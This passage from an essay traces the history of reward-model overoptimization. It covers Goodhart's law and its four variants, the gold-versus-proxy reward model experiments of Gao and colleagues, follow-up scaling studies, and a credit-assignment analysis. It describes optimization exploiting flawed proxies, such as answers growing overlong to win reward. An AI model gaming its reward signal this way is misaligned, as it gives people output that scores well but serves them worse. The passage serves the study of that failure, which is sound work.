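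The 2020 paper is a useful test of how much Goodhart's law contributed. Its 73 references don't include Goodhart, Campbell or any alignment work on Goodhart's law. The researchers had surely heard the adage, but they could have found that quality rises and then falls from the summarization literature and their own experiments. They describe the work as partly a response to long-term worries about misaligned systems, so they did have alignment motives. But they would probably have found the same result without the adage.

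### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Meanwhile, other alignment researchers were trying to make the adage more precise. An EA Forum reading list dates Scott Garrabrant's "Goodhart Taxonomy" to 30 December 2017. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant credits David Manheim with helping to turn it into a paper. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail.

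- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of related problems in alignment, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** very high scores lie outside the range in which the proxy and the goal went together. An instrument may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, which changes the relationship between its readings and storm damage.
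- **Causal:** someone changes the proxy without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks but teaches them nothing.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

This passes the distinction test for a useful new term because the variants call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as probably the easiest to beat, since statistical correction can allow for the noise, which is essentially Smith and Winkler's remedy. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the ordinary data may give no sign that the relationship is about to change.

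Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's law most closely to the adversarial variant, which fits the difference between a dishonest police force and a fixed reward model. Their paper's first sentence also uses the word "overoptimization" for pushing any metric too far.

### How Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization

Tracing the full curve takes a very large number of judgements, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth.

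1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher gold score as better.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. They kept back a tenth of the comparisons for testing.
3. They optimized a language model's answers against one of the proxies.
4. They checked how the gold model scored those answers. The optimization itself never used the gold score.

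They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

One sample question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a worse one about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But with 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes that had a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge". Results for single questions are erratic, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many questions.

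To measure how much optimization had taken place, the researchers used KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted one curve for each method. R is the average gold score, counted from 0 at the start:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

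reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial improvement and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts it, with separate values for each method. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then rises to a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and falls back to 0 at d = 5. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers say it probably doesn't hold near that point.

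The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10, and the prediction held. Because d, the square root of the divergence, grows slowly with n, this 60-fold increase in answers raised it only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Still, few of the other findings in this dispute include a numerical prediction made before the test.

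Larger proxies were more robust, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size (for reinforcement learning, α hardly changed). More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

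The gold model also limits these experiments. They can show how a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how the gold model departs from people's choices or how those choices depart from what people want. The summarizers that copied sentences are an example of the last problem, which no experiment of this design would detect.

### Why ordinary noise can't explain the fall

The simplest explanation for overoptimization is the regressional one, in which the proxy score is the true score plus random noise. Suppose the true score and the noise are independent and follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), with an average of 0. Optimization selects an answer with a proxy score of 2. What true score should we expect it to have?

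The true score and the noise add up to 2. Because they have the same distribution, their expected values are equal, so each is 1. We should therefore expect the answer to be better than average, but by only half as much as its score of 2 suggests.

If the variances differ, the expected true score is a different share of the proxy score c:

expected true score = c × variance of true score ÷ (variance of true score + variance of noise)

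If the noise has three times the variance of the true score, the true score's share of the proxy's variance is a quarter, so a proxy score of 2 implies an expected true score of 0.5. This share is always above zero, so noise of this kind can make results fall short of the proxy score, but a higher proxy score still implies a higher expected true score. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and draw the same conclusion. Since their gold scores did fall, something other than this noise must have caused the decline.

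This formula is much older than AI alignment. Truman Kelley, the psychologist who named the jangle fallacy, used it in the 1920s to estimate a pupil's true ability from a test score.

With a different kind of noise, the true score could fall as the proxy score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true scores, the proxy and the goal can be negatively related among the highest proxy scores. For example, suppose a proxy is exactly right except for one answer in a thousand, where a glitch adds 100 points. An answer with a proxy score of 3 almost certainly has a true score of 3, which is very good, but one with a proxy score of 100 almost certainly has the glitch, so its expected true score is only 0.

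Even then, noise unrelated to quality can't make the top-scoring answer worse, on average, than one picked at random, because improving an answer never reduces its chance of scoring highest. However, the fitted best-of-n curve falls below its starting point if optimization continues far enough. If the curve is accurate at that distance, the proxy's errors must be related to quality.

Gao and colleagues think the extremal variant is mainly responsible. For example, if longer answers are nearly always better in the training data, a proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer helps. The team had seen overlong answers in other experiments. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

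### What the paper took from each source

Gao and colleagues give Goodhart's law as a reason for the study, but they use the taxonomy of its four variants mainly in one part of the discussion, after reporting the results. There they interpret α as partly reflecting regressional effects and β as mostly reflecting extremal ones. A reader could understand the gold model, the proxies, both formulas and the test at 60,000 answers without knowing the taxonomy. It was mainly useful for explaining the results and suggesting what to study next.

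They also write that their systems weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so they don't expect the results to include adversarial effects. The experiment therefore leaves out deliberate manipulation, the part of the social science that Campbell knew best.

Their reference list includes Campbell, Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant, and Stiennon and colleagues, but not Smith and Winkler, Wu and colleagues, or Paulus and colleagues. Someone who saw only this list would conclude that the idea came from social science and alignment, and that the translation and summarization research played no part.

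Following the citations back another step corrects that impression. Gao and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues, who cite Paulus and colleagues for overoptimization. These citations trace the relevant idea, unlike those linking underspecification to alignment research, so the summarization work by Paulus and colleagues deserves some credit even though the 2022 paper doesn't mention it. The case for crediting Smith and Winkler is weaker. Their result closely matches the regressional variant, but resemblance alone doesn't show influence, and anyone who knows the statistics of noisy measurements could have derived the formula without them.

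### Follow-up studies in 2024 and 2026

Later researchers have built on the 2022 results, which is some evidence that the measurements were valuable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. Without a proxy score to exploit, these methods might be expected to avoid overoptimization. They tested three of the methods on language models of three sizes and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

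Performance again tended to rise and then fall. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak, most models did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, which has the same general shape as the best-of-n formula. The rise and fall therefore seems more general than either equation.

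Rafailov and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with coining the term "reward over-optimization", probably because it made the term popular. Stiennon and colleagues had already used "over-optimization" for reward models in 2020, and Manheim and Garrabrant had used "overoptimization" for metrics in 2018.

The 2022 paper had left open how the amount of training data affects the curve, because α and β varied less neatly with data than with the size of the proxy. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer:

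largest possible gain ≈ a constant × √(the smaller of K and log M)

K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Too little of either stops the gain from growing. With few comparisons, permitting more divergence doesn't increase the gain and risks overoptimization. Extra data helps surprisingly little because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

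Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so that experiment can't really distinguish the two. The version with the square root fit significantly better for the larger proxies when the comparisons contained no errors. The researchers didn't use human judgements or train a language model by reinforcement learning, and they list both as future work.

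Their theory models optimization as using noisy comparisons to choose the best of many random values, which is close to the problem Smith and Winkler studied. They don't cite Smith and Winkler either. They trace the square root of K to analyses of selection bias in statistics, including a 2016 analysis by Daniel Russo and James Zou. Mainstream statisticians therefore had part of the mathematics for the rising side of the curve six years before the 2022 paper.

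### Who supplied which part

The six parts of a finding now have different suppliers.

| Part | Social science and decision analysis | Translation and summarization | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Campbell and Goodhart: measures fail under pressure | Wu and colleagues: no visible benefit; Paulus and colleagues: clear decline | Stiennon and colleagues: rise and fall with a reward model |
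| Name | Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, optimizer's curse | None of its own | Overoptimization |
| Distinction | Smith and Winkler: disappointment without bias | Automatic score against human rating | Manheim and Garrabrant: four variants |
| Formal definition | Smith and Winkler: model of noisy estimates | None | Manheim and Garrabrant: simple models; Gao and colleagues: fitted curves |
| Experiment | None on reward models | Comparisons before and after training | Stiennon and colleagues: human judges; Gao and colleagues: full curves and a prediction |
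| Remedy | Adjust noisy estimates | Combined training | Penalty borrowed from work on music and dialogue; fresh human feedback |

Alignment research deserves the most credit for the experiment and for distinguishing between the causes. It deserves little credit for discovering the phenomenon, because Paulus and colleagues had seen a score rise while quality fell three years before Stiennon and colleagues did. The remedies came from several sources. Gao and colleagues recommend training a new reward model on fresh feedback as the language model changes. Under their simplest assumptions, doing this k times adds β × d × log k to the final gold score.

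### How the answer depends on the assumptions

Putting a number on this requires guessing what each side would have done alone. Suppose the finding is the measured curve, it arrived in 2022, and each year of having it before 2030 is worth 1 unit, for a total of 8. The counterfactual dates below are invented to show how much the number depends on them.

The first calculation assumes that alignment researchers alone would have succeeded in 2022 and mainstream researchers alone in 2023. Without alignment research the finding would be worth 7, so alignment's but-for credit is 8 − 7 = 1. Alignment adds 8 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley credit is (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5.

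If mainstream researchers alone would have needed until 2028, their work alone would be worth 2. Alignment's but-for credit is then 8 − 2 = 6, and its Shapley credit is (8 + 6)/2 = 7.

Now suppose alignment researchers could not have succeeded without mainstream methods. With a mainstream date of 2023, alignment adds nothing if counted first and 1 if counted second. Its but-for credit is still 1, but its Shapley credit drops to (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

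| Mainstream work alone succeeds in | Alignment work needs mainstream methods? | Alignment's but-for credit | Alignment's Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2028 | No | 6 | 7 |
| 2023 | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2028 | Yes | 6 | 3 |

The but-for credit depends only on the mainstream date. The Shapley credit also depends on whether alignment researchers needed mainstream methods, and sometimes on the horizon. If we counted the years up to 2040 instead of 2030, the Shapley credit in the first row would rise from 4.5 to 9.5, while the but-for credit would stay at 1.

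Whether alignment "needed mainstream methods" depends on what counts as a mainstream method. Gao and colleagues could not have done their experiment without neural networks and reinforcement learning. But they probably didn't need the evidence that BLEU and ROUGE can mislead, because a team that was already training reward models would have noticed the fall sooner or later.

The date when mainstream researchers would have measured overoptimization depends on what we remove from the history. If we remove only the 2022 paper, 2023 or 2024 seems reasonable. ChatGPT appeared a month after the paper and gave many companies a commercial reason to learn how far they could optimize against a reward model. If we remove all alignment research, we also lose the early work on learning from human preferences, which others might have taken one to three more years to develop. Mainstream researchers would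 then have had fewer reward models to study, so 2025 or later is easier to believe. A date of 2028 would mean that they used reward models for years without carefully measuring a failure that summarization researchers had noticed in 2017.

An honest estimate of alignment's credit is therefore a range, stated with the assumptions that largely determine it, rather than a single figure such as 4.5 years. With these invented dates, alignment's but-for credit is 1 to 6 years, depending almost entirely on how soon mainstream researchers would have measured the curve themselves. Its Shapley credit is 0.5 to 7 years, depending also on whether the calculation assumes that alignment researchers could have succeeded alone.
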